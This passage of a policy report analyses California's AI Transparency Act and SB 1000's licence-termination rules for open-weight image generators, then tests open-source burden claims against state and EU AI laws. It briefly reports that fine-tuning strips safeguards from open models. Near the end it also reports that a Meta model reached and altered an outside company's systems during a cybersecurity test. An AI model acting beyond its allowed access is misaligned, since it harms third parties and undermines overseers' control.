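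The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942. In that version, the California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) applied to a "covered provider", anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. The provider had to do three main things:

- offer a free tool with which people could check whether its system had made or altered a piece of content
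- give users the option of a visible label
- put a hidden, machine-readable label into the images, video and audio that its system created

The hidden label, which the act calls a latent disclosure, had to include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It had to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The act required no label for text, so developers of models that produce only text had nothing to embed.

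A person running a downloaded image generator can delete the code that adds the label or retrain the model to leave it out. The act dealt with this by requiring any provider that licensed its system to make the licensee agree by contract to keep the system able to add the hidden label. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

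A provider that broke the act faced a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, so ignoring the revocation duty for 30 days could have cost $150,000. The state or a local government could ask a court for an injunction against a licensee that carried on after revocation. The act was due to apply from January 2026, but a later amendment, AB 853, postponed it until 2 August that year.

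Even the duty to revoke a licence is only conditional under the six-step test this report uses to sort obligations. A provider that has published its weights can still revoke a licence by sending a message, provided that the licence allows termination. The duty applies only when the provider knows that a licensee has disabled the label. Without that limit, the provider would have to find every such licensee and terminate their licences, including licensees it had never heard of. The duty requires control through the licence and does not address control of the weights. After the revocation, a stranger's copy would keep producing unlabelled pictures unless the stranger obeyed or a court intervened.

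A provider had to choose a suitable licence at release. Once it had published a model under irrevocable terms, it could not lawfully do what the act would later require, whatever it knew about the licensee. This conflict became the main point of dispute over SB 1000, a bill to revise the act.

### The dispute over irrevocable licences

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the original act, introduced SB 1000 to correct it before it took effect. The bill made two changes that mattered to publishers. It deleted the million-user threshold, so the act would cover every publicly accessible system. It also rewrote the revocation rule, and the June draft's version was stricter than the original in some respects.

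Under that draft, a provider's licence had to require compliance with the act, as far as technically feasible, and had to let the provider revoke, suspend or terminate the licensee's permission. If the provider knew that an "identifiable" licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied, it had to terminate the permission within 72 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system and stop making it available, including any copy or modified version. The draft stated that providers did not have to monitor or investigate their licensees.

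*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 June, described the new wording as a way to make the rule compatible with common licensing practices. No organisation had registered outright opposition by then. TechNet, a technology industry association that supported the bill with reservations, objected that it left model developers to police downstream use and wanted the duties to fall directly on licensees.

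Later that month GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments. Black Forest Labs develops image generators, so the act applied to its products. The coalition objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design. A programmer who builds on someone else's work needs to know that its author cannot later withdraw permission, and so does everyone who builds on the result. A duty to revoke would make such licences unusable for the models covered and create uncertainty for projects that depended on those models.

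The coalition also considered the duty unnecessary, because the act already covered developers who modified and deployed a system. This argument depended on the bill's other main change, the removal of the user threshold. Under the original threshold, a small company that stripped the label from a downloaded model and had fewer than a million users was not a covered provider, so the act could constrain it only through the licence. Without the threshold, the company would have labelling duties of its own. According to a Senate analysis reproduced in CalMatters (2026), the bill deleted the threshold so that the obligations would also fall on people who download and modify open-source systems.

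The coalition instead proposed the approach of a separate EU code on transparency. According to GitHub's summary, an open-source developer does enough under that code if its documentation tells downstream users about good practice.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, rejected the objection. Kühn (2026) set out its reply on 3 July in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He made separate arguments about the systems, permissive licences such as MIT and BSD, and "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to keep them under the same terms.

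Kühn argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI was free software. Most people reach these systems through a thin app connected to a company's private servers, and GitHub had not named any product that the rule would block. Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a template letter for the public to send to Becker, repeated that none of the companies released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence.

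That is a fair criticism of how companies use the phrase "open source", but it does not answer the objection, which concerns the terms of the licence. Black Forest Labs published the weights of one of its image generators, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0 in 2024. That licence is irrevocable, whether or not a model released without its training data counts as free software.

Kühn conceded that the MIT and BSD licences are irrevocable, but pointed out that they also let a distributor add its own terms, so a company could publish a model under the MIT licence plus a term that satisfied California. This works for future releases but not for copies that people already hold under the plain licence. The extra term would also remove the certainty that makes the plain licence attractive.

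Kühn argued that the GPL already provides for termination. A person who breaks its terms loses the permission it gives, and the June draft's change from "revoke" to "terminate" matched the GPL's wording. The GPL also requires anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and an outside obligation to stop distributing the software. If a court still found a conflict, Kühn thought an additional term could resolve it.

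However, the GPL's termination works differently from what the draft required. It takes effect when someone breaks the GPL, which lets people modify software as they like, including by removing a label. A licensee who removed one could comply fully with the licence while violating California law. The clause about outside obligations would stop that person from distributing the model but not from running it privately, which the draft prohibited.

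The coalition was right that several common licences gave developers no power to do what the draft required. But developers can choose different licences, as the Conservancy correctly argued, so nothing in the draft made compliance impossible for a model not yet published. The coalition thought that enforcing a label did not justify giving up standard open licences, while the Conservancy valued the label more and doubted that these companies were defending free software at all. Neither side's argument depended on whether ending a licence would stop a copy from running.

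### What SB 1000 became

The termination duty stayed in the bill for most of the summer. In August, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) still described a bill that would cut the revocation deadline from 96 hours to 72. The legislature changed the clause before final passage. Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect at once, so the 96-hour rule had been in force for less than two months. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented the day's legislation as strengthening the Transparency Act, although the new text was less strict on licensing.

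A provider no longer has to put any particular term in its licence. When it licenses the system, it must tell licensees about their obligations under the act, which a publisher can do with a paragraph in the licence file. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to terminate the licensee's permission or to notify the licensee of the violation and of its duty to report back.

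Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes a process of notice, remediation and reporting that replaces the revocation rule. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to either bring the system into compliance or stop using it and stop making it available, and to report which it did. A provider that receives no report, or a report that the licensee did neither, must inform the state's Attorney General.

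| | Original act | June 2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Licensee must keep the ability to add the hidden label | Licensee must comply, and provider may terminate | None required, but provider must inform the licensee of its duties |
| What triggers action | Provider knows that a licensee removed the ability | Provider knows that an identifiable licensee broke compliance | The same as in the June draft |
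| What the provider must do | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system | Stop using it or making it available | After a notice, comply or stop, and report within 96 hours |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Expressly none | Expressly none |
| Class of the provider's duty | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

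Suppose a small studio downloads an image generator under an Apache licence, removes the hidden label and offers the result on its website. The publisher reads about this on a forum. It cannot revoke the licence, but it can email the studio within 72 hours and, if it gets no reply in the next 96 hours, write to the Attorney General. The case could reach the state about a week after the discovery. If the label was removed by someone using an anonymous account with no contact details, the licensee is probably not "identifiable" and the publisher has no duty to act.

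The coalition got most of what it wanted, since a publisher can now comply without changing an irrevocable licence. It did not get the EU approach it had proposed, because a general notice in the documentation is not enough once the publisher knows of a particular violation. Publishers must now also report their own users to the authorities, which some may dislike.

Under the final text's licensing clause, a licensee must comply or stop using the model only if it receives a notice. If a provider terminates the licence without sending one, the clause does not expressly order the licensee to stop, as both earlier versions did. The former licensee would still be using the model without permission, and may have labelling duties of its own. The final text also drops the earlier provision for injunctions against licensees, leaving civil penalties. Because a notice starts a clearer legal process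 than termination alone, a provider that wants a licensee to stop would do well to send one even if it also terminates the licence.

Lawsuits begun under the old rules cannot continue if the conduct would be lawful under the new ones. A provider that failed to revoke a licence in August would therefore have a strong defence if it had notified the licensee in time and otherwise followed the new process.

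### Hidden labels on downloaded models

SB 1000 also rewrote the duty to add the hidden label, in wording that is more awkward for publishers. A provider must include the label in content its system creates "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with.

The most natural reading of the act is that the publisher must build in the best label it can and is not responsible for what feasible measures cannot prevent. Without the words on feasibility, the duty would extend to every picture from every copy. A strict reader could instead conclude that nobody may publish an image generator whose labelling function a downloader can remove, which at present means nearly any image generator. But the act sets out a procedure for licensees who modify a system so that it no longer complies, and that procedure would be much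 less useful if publishing a modifiable system were already unlawful.

Watermarking is weak even without deliberate tampering. The Assembly committee noted that screenshots, file compression and ordinary image editors can strip watermarks fairly easily. It also described how someone can give a real photograph a false label by passing it through an AI system.

A developer can meet the other main duty, offering a free tool for checking labels, without controlling the weights. SB 1000 lets a provider direct users to another organisation's tool if that tool complies with the act, can read the provider's labels and is easy to reach from the provider's system. This option matters more now that the act covers hobbyists who publish a fine-tuned model as well as companies with a million users.

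### What download sites will have to do

AB 853 will give publishers another way to act on copies that other people repost. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not add the required labels. The definition of these sites is garbled, and SB 1000 did not fix the grammar, but it seems clearly aimed at sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Both belonged to the coalition that objected to the bill.

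If a publisher finds a version of its image generator with the label removed, it can tell the site hosting it. The site then knows about the version and risks a penalty of $5,000 per violation if it keeps offering the file. The publisher does not need a revocable licence for this, or even the name of the person who uploaded the file. SB 1000 also deleted the threshold of a million users, so more systems need labels and a site may have to remove a wider range of them.

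A site's lawyers may respond by removing any model that draws a complaint, or by requiring uploaders to certify compliance, which would burden people who have done nothing wrong. The rule also depends on what the site knows, so a site that does few checks may not know enough for the rule to apply. It does not cover a file that someone passes to a friend or keeps on their own machine.

Within those limits, a notice to a download site is likely to do more than a notice to an anonymous licensee, because the site can delete the page. Such a rule would not have helped Microsoft's researchers with WizardLM-2 in April 2024, because it covers systems such as image generators that lack the required labels. WizardLM-2 was a text model, and its developers discovered a day after release that they had skipped a safety test. California has no equivalent rule for that situation.

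## Which open-source burden claims survive the sorting

Most of the familiar complaints about safety rules and open-weight models date from the summer of 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. The bill never became law, but people still raise the same complaints against laws with quite different duties. To test a burden claim, one has to find the provision it concerns, look up that provision's class and check whether the law covers the developer.

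The open letter of July 2026 contains less to test because its signatories do not object to any particular safety duty. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads it as an argument against banning or limiting open-weight models.

### Shutting down other people's copies

SIIA (2024), a software trade association writing with other industry groups, objected in May that developers would have to build "full shutdown capabilities into their models". The objection was sound. The bill's definition of a shutdown at the time, read literally, covered every copy outside government, and no developer that had published its weights could have complied.

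Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, made a narrower point on 2 August. By then the duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, but the bill did not limit "covered models" in the same way. A month earlier, Senator Wiener (2024), who wrote the bill, had told the firm that amendments made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The firm was right that a gap remained, and amendments later in August closed it.

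Representative Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, worried instead that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time. But customers of a hosted model already run that risk. A business that downloads the weights avoids the risk, and the final bill would not have changed that. Wiener (2024) replied that the developer of an open-sourced model would no longer be responsible for being able to shut it down.

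Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a shutdown switch. That is a real engineering risk, but a switch that works only on the developer's own servers does not endanger downloaded copies.

None of the three state laws contains a shutdown duty. The closest European rules concern withdrawal and recall, and a publisher can comply with them unless the Commission requires downloaded copies to stop running. The claim would become true again if Congress passed Lieu and Moran's proposed shutdown bill without limiting it to copies the developer controls.

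### What a publisher cannot see

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, compared a model with a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. They thought that developers of open models could not control users' actions without seriously harming privacy. Slater likewise objects to broad requirements for developers to monitor and control downstream use.

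The state laws don't require developers to monitor users. The EU's Code requires post-market monitoring, but most of its suggested methods work without usage logs. The claim that open-source developers can't do the required monitoring therefore holds only for a developer that has promised in its own framework to monitor every copy. Privacy is still a good reason not to create a stricter duty, because a developer could see private use only if the software reported back from users' machines.

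Developers can publish weights without violating California's or the Code's requirements to protect them from theft. California requires a framework to cover only "unreleased" weights, and the Code's security commitment ends at publication. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Mozilla and its partners claimed in their letters that a duty to protect weights contradicts publishing them. Andreessen Horowitz did list cybersecurity among SB 1047's expensive duties, but its objection was to the cost.

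The other claim is that a publisher cannot report incidents it never sees. The signatories of the July 2026 letter, including Microsoft, concede that modified versions are hard to trace. They are right, but every incident-reporting duty in these laws depends on what the developer discovers or has reason to believe, so a publisher breaks no rule by not knowing about an incident. The lack of logs therefore burdens regulators more than publishers, because regulators will hear of fewer incidents.

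### Answering for strangers' modifications

Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, accused Wiener in June 2024 of placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren thought SB 1047 would make original developers liable for other people's misuse and lead them to stop releasing open models.

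This claim rests on the duty to safeguard a model and its derivatives before release. A developer could always comply by withholding the weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (2024) concluded that this might be the only way to comply, because Meta probably couldn't stop downloaders from training away a model's refusals. Later tests support that conclusion, since none of the 21 models in TamperBench kept its safeguards under attack. The critics were right that the bill could prevent the open release of a model that was dangerous without its refusals.

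Wiener defended the bill's liability as narrow. Only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had failed to evaluate its model or reduce the risk and a catastrophe had followed. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that he also said a developer would not be responsible once someone had effectively turned its model into a different one. That excluded the most heavily altered copies, but a developer could still be liable for a copy altered only slightly to remove its refusals.

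The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some releases, but told Understanding AI that if it did, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". The article's author thought this made sense for truly existential risks but not for ordinary ones. Truck makers don't have to certify that nobody will turn their trucks into bombs with fertiliser and diesel fuel. A model that helps attackers may help defenders even more, and it was unclear whether a court would let a developer count that benefit.

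California's enacted law, SB 53, requires much less. A publisher must consider what others might do with the model when assessing catastrophic risk, but the law does not forbid releasing it. New York dropped its ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, so the critics may have helped make some of their own claims outdated.

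The claim partly holds in the EU. The Code requires safeguards robust enough against fine-tuning to keep a model's risks acceptable, and a developer must withhold a dangerous model if its safeguards don't meet that standard.

### Vague duties and missing standards

SB 1047 at first required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill defined this phrase only by saying it did not mean full or practical certainty. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face called the definition open-ended. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, said at an event that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply.

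Meta and Lofgren added that nobody had yet agreed on the tests such a duty would need. Wiener answered that the US standards agency NIST had already drafted guidance and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never legislate. The legislature later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Courts know that standard well from negligence cases, but developers still have to guess how a court would apply it to a new technology.

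California's and New York's enacted laws have less of this problem because they mostly require a developer to describe its own approach and then follow it, so loose wording tends to give the developer more freedom. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that metrics for audits were missing. California has since adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

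The vagueness of the European rules is more serious, because three of the Code's duties could depend on control of the weights if the Commission read "appropriate" or "as necessary" strictly. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, cited legal uncertainty as a reason when the company refused to sign the Code in July 2025. The uncertainty is also worse for a publisher than for a host, because a host can still add a better safeguard if the Commission later finds the old one inadequate.

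It is harder to show that vagueness deters releases. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release a multimodal Llama model in Europe. Press reports at the time attributed that decision mainly to data protection law, so it is weak evidence about safety duties. Mistral and Amazon, which have signed the Code, published new weights in late 2026, after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Those releases show that the duties do not deter everyone, though a company that quietly decides not to publish leaves no record.

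### Small firms and state borders

NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, warned that SB 1047 would bring burdensome compliance costs and uncertainty about which models it covered. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm responded that even young AI companies routinely spend that much, but its evidence was the money start-ups had raised from investors, which can pay for several models and many other expenses.

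Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This is hard to reconcile with Lofgren's complaint that the bill left the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies. Because the bill did this, a start-up that fine-tuned a large open model would mostly have escaped the duties.

The claim that these obligations overburden small firms is harder to sustain under SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A draft set the threshold at $100 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed to avoid overburdening start-ups. The EU has no revenue test, so the claim survives there for a small company that trains a large enough model. In both places, though, the claim is about the developer's size, so it also applies to small companies that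 keep their weights closed.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a claim that does depend on openness. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, they argue that an open developer cannot keep its model out of a particular state. They contrast this with the position of pork producers, who lost a 2023 Supreme Court challenge to a California animal-welfare law. The producers could follow California's rules everywhere, keep a separate line of production for California, or stop selling there, while a developer that publishes its weights can only follow the rules everywhere.

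Perault and Ramaswamy are right about this, and their point also applies to the final RAISE Act. The practical burden seems small, however, because a developer can write one framework and one report for all the states. It would be much greater if states began to require conflicting changes to the model itself. Perault and Ramaswamy overstate the reach of state proposals when they add that these would cover every open-source model developer. Even the stricter version of the RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's decision applied only to large developers.

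### The verdicts

The next table adds the claim by GitHub and its partners that developers cannot revoke open-source licences. California's AI Transparency Act originally required providers to revoke licences, but SB 1000 now lets them send a notice instead.

| Claim | Who made it | Provision and class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is impossible | SIIA, Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047's shutdown clause: control-dependent at first, conditional later | Fails against the state laws as enacted, but was right about the earliest draft |
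| Monitoring is impossible | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Slater | The Code's post-market monitoring: mostly continuing, without control | Fails |
| Security duties contradict publication | None of the critics above | Protection of unreleased weights: release-time for a published model | Fails |
| Incidents cannot be seen | Signatories of the 2026 letter, who say only that copies are hard to trace | Incident reporting: conditional | Fails as an objection, though the observation is true |
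| Developers answer for strangers' modifications | Meta, Lofgren | Safeguards that survive fine-tuning: release-time | Survives in part, in the EU, for models that are dangerous without safeguards |
| Licences cannot be revoked | GitHub and partners | California's AI Transparency Act: conditional | Fails against the final text, but was right about earlier versions |
| Paperwork and testing favour large firms | Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy | Documents: continuing, without control. Testing: release-time | Survives in part, in the EU, for small firms of any kind |
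| Vague duties deter release | Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Meta | "Appropriate" and "as necessary" in the Code: conditional | Survives in part, because the EU wording is vague but evidence of deterrence is thin |
| A publisher cannot avoid one state's law | Perault and Ramaswamy | Territorial scope, which has no class | Survives, at little present cost |

### How many open-weight models the thresholds cover

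The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power developers use to train their models. In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz cited Epoch's data to say that at least three models had been trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. Of these, only Llama's weights were public. In July 2024, Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations.

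As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per training token for each weight used on that token. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, so training them takes much less computation than their total size suggests. The next table extends the count by applying the rule to figures that four developers have published.

| Open-weight model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
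|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2 also exceeded 10^25. At least four open-weight models from four developers had therefore passed that level by the end of August 2025, and none of the four reached 10^26. Models released in 2026 may well have raised these numbers.

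Mistral's Large 4 shows why a current count is difficult. If all of its trillion weights are used for every token, about 17 trillion training tokens would take the model past 10^26 operations and bring it under the American laws. If only 32 billion are, as in Kimi K2, the same training would use about a third of 10^25 operations and fall below even the European threshold. The three state laws don't require a developer to publish its training compute. The AI Act does require the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. For the European threshold, that list would be a better source than outside estimates.

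Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the number of models above its threshold would at least triple within a year and soon include many from start-ups, because training compute was growing about fourfold annually. But some leading open developers used less compute. Kimi K2 came out a year after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth as much. This weakens the claim that the laws burden open-source AI in general, but it also means that a very capable open-weight model can fall below every threshold. Understanding AI warned in 2024 that a law exempting ever more powerful models would be nothing to celebrate if those models are dangerous.

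### Two developers compared

The table lists the duties of two hypothetical American developers once all the laws are fully in force, which in Illinois means from January 2028. One is a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue that publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The other is an independent start-up with $80 million in annual revenue that publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Both allow downloads everywhere, including the EU, and neither hosts its model.

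| Duty | The $2 billion firm | The $80 million start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish, follow and yearly review a safety framework, and publish changes within 30 days | California, New York, Illinois | None |
| Publish a transparency report at release, with summaries of risk assessments | California, New York, Illinois | None |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | None |
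| Avoid misleading statements, justify redactions and keep the full text | California, New York, Illinois | None |
| Report safety incidents it discovers | California, New York, Illinois, EU | EU |
| Protect and inform whistleblowers | California, Illinois | None |
| Register and help pay for oversight | New York, Illinois | None |
| Hire a yearly auditor, publish the results and keep the report | Illinois | None |
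| Notify the Commission and appoint an EU representative | EU | EU |
| Keep technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | EU | EU |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content | EU | EU |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate systemic risks | EU | EU |
| Secure the weights until publication | EU | EU |

The firm owes every duty in the three state laws and the AI Act, but it can perform them all without controlling downloaded copies, as long as it writes its framework for a model with published weights and the Commission interprets "mitigate" reasonably. Its main legal risk therefore comes from earlier promises, such as a statement that it monitors all its models.

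The start-up owes nothing under the three state laws because its model is below their compute threshold. Under the AI Act it has the same duties as the firm, and releasing the model as open source removes none of them because the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the start-up excluded the EU in its licence, it could shift these duties to any company that built the model into a European product.

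If the start-up later trained a model with more than 10^26 operations while its revenue stayed at $80 million, seven of California's 14 duties would apply to it. They include a basic transparency report, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's civil penalty would still not apply. But if a large company controlled the start-up, California would count that company's revenue too, and all 14 duties could apply.

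### What compliance might cost

Neither developer faces a duty that is plainly impossible, so cost is all that remains of most burden claims. The figures that Perault and Ramaswamy cite come from other areas of law. One study they cite found that after the EU enacted its privacy law, small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. That law applies to businesses of every size that handle Europeans' personal data. Half of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the other half only to developers of models above the compute threshold, so the 12% figure is weak evidence of what SB 53 costs.

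The other figure comes from a legislative committee's fiscal summary of California's AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions. The committee described the costs to local government agencies as unknown but possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This figure concerns public budgets under a different bill, so it does not measure what a frontier developer would spend on safety duties.

Understanding AI put the price of 10^26 operations at about $100 million in 2024. At that price, the firm's model would have cost about $200 million to train and the start-up's about $30 million. Suppose each then spends $1 million on computing for worst-case tests. No law sets that amount, but it is the bottom of the seven-figure range that OpenAI's researchers assumed for an attacker.

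| | The $2 billion firm | The $80 million start-up |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million of testing as a share of training cost | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| The same as a share of annual revenue | 0.05% | 1.25% |
| Maximum EU fine | $60 million, or 3% of revenue | €15 million, or roughly a fifth of revenue |

The same test costs the start-up 25 times as large a share of its revenue. Staff and legal advice would add to the bill, and they also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Andreessen Horowitz is therefore right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. The EU's maximum fine widens the difference, although the Commission may impose much less.

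Publishing the weights raises some of these costs and lowers others. A publisher has to test versions of the model that hostile users might train, while a host can often skip those tests. But the publisher does not pay for the filters, account checks and round-the-clock response team that a host may promise in its framework. Anyone who claims that safety rules cost open developers more has to compare the added costs with the avoided ones, and the figures from privacy law and AB 1018 do not provide that comparison.

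### Whether responsibility should follow control

The sorting shows which duties need control of the weights, but not whether a legislature should impose them on a developer that chose to give up that control.

Slater's case against doing so rests partly on an example from outside AI. In 2025 California required companies that provide operating systems to ask for users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to apps. That works for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central accounts. After open-source developers objected, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it, while keeping the rules for the companies that can carry them out.

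The reasoning is that a duty protects people only if someone can perform it. Fining a developer for failing to switch off a copy that someone else runs would not stop the copy, but a duty on the cloud company hosting it might. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also wanted legislators to assign responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm.

Linux volunteers are a poor model for frontier developers, though. They never had central accounts to give up, whereas a frontier developer starts with the only copy of its model and decides what to do with it. If publishing the weights ends a duty, the company can escape that duty by doing what makes the danger hardest to correct. Slater does not want a general exemption for open developers, and he could answer that duties before release still apply because the developer has control then. That answer works for dangers found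 in testing but not for those discovered a year later.

MacCarthy treats publishing the weights as the company's choice. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that it makes no sense to excuse the new model from the same testing and risk reduction just because Meta has made a separate business decision about how to distribute it. On this view, a company that cannot keep a duty after publishing the weights has a reason not to publish them.

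Regulators in other fields also ask for more evidence before an irreversible act, such as releasing a genetically modified insect into the wild. But they also consider how dangerous the insect is. A flat duty to be able to shut down every copy would forbid publishing any model above a compute threshold, including one that could do no serious harm. The argument from choice therefore needs a condition about danger, such as the Code's requirement that risks be acceptable. MacCarthy's own proposal has one, since it would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment.

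The signatories of the July 2026 letter would reply that such a ban does not account for the benefits of open release. Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and independent researchers can find flaws in open weights that a closed company might miss. This is a strong argument for counting benefits when deciding whether to release a model, but it is weaker when the model gives attackers a new ability before defenders have had time to prepare.

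MacCarthy also addresses the objection that people can remove any safeguards he would require for open models. He replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. This comparison is only partly convincing, because distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place, and a host can refuse to offer fine-tuning or inspect the data customers use for it. He is more convincing when he says that developers are not excused from adding safeguards just because people can remove them.

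MacCarthy would enforce a ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies, because most people need one or the other to get a large model or run it. He accepts that offshore facilities would be out of reach without international cooperation. His approach to enforcement puts duties on whoever has control at the time, much as Slater recommends. They still disagree about what the original developer owes when a model that passed its tests turns out to be dangerous after publication. If duties depend on control, the developer must issue a warning, withdraw the file and give whatever help it can. It may also have to answer for the harm it can no longer stop if publishing was itself a choice to accept that risk.
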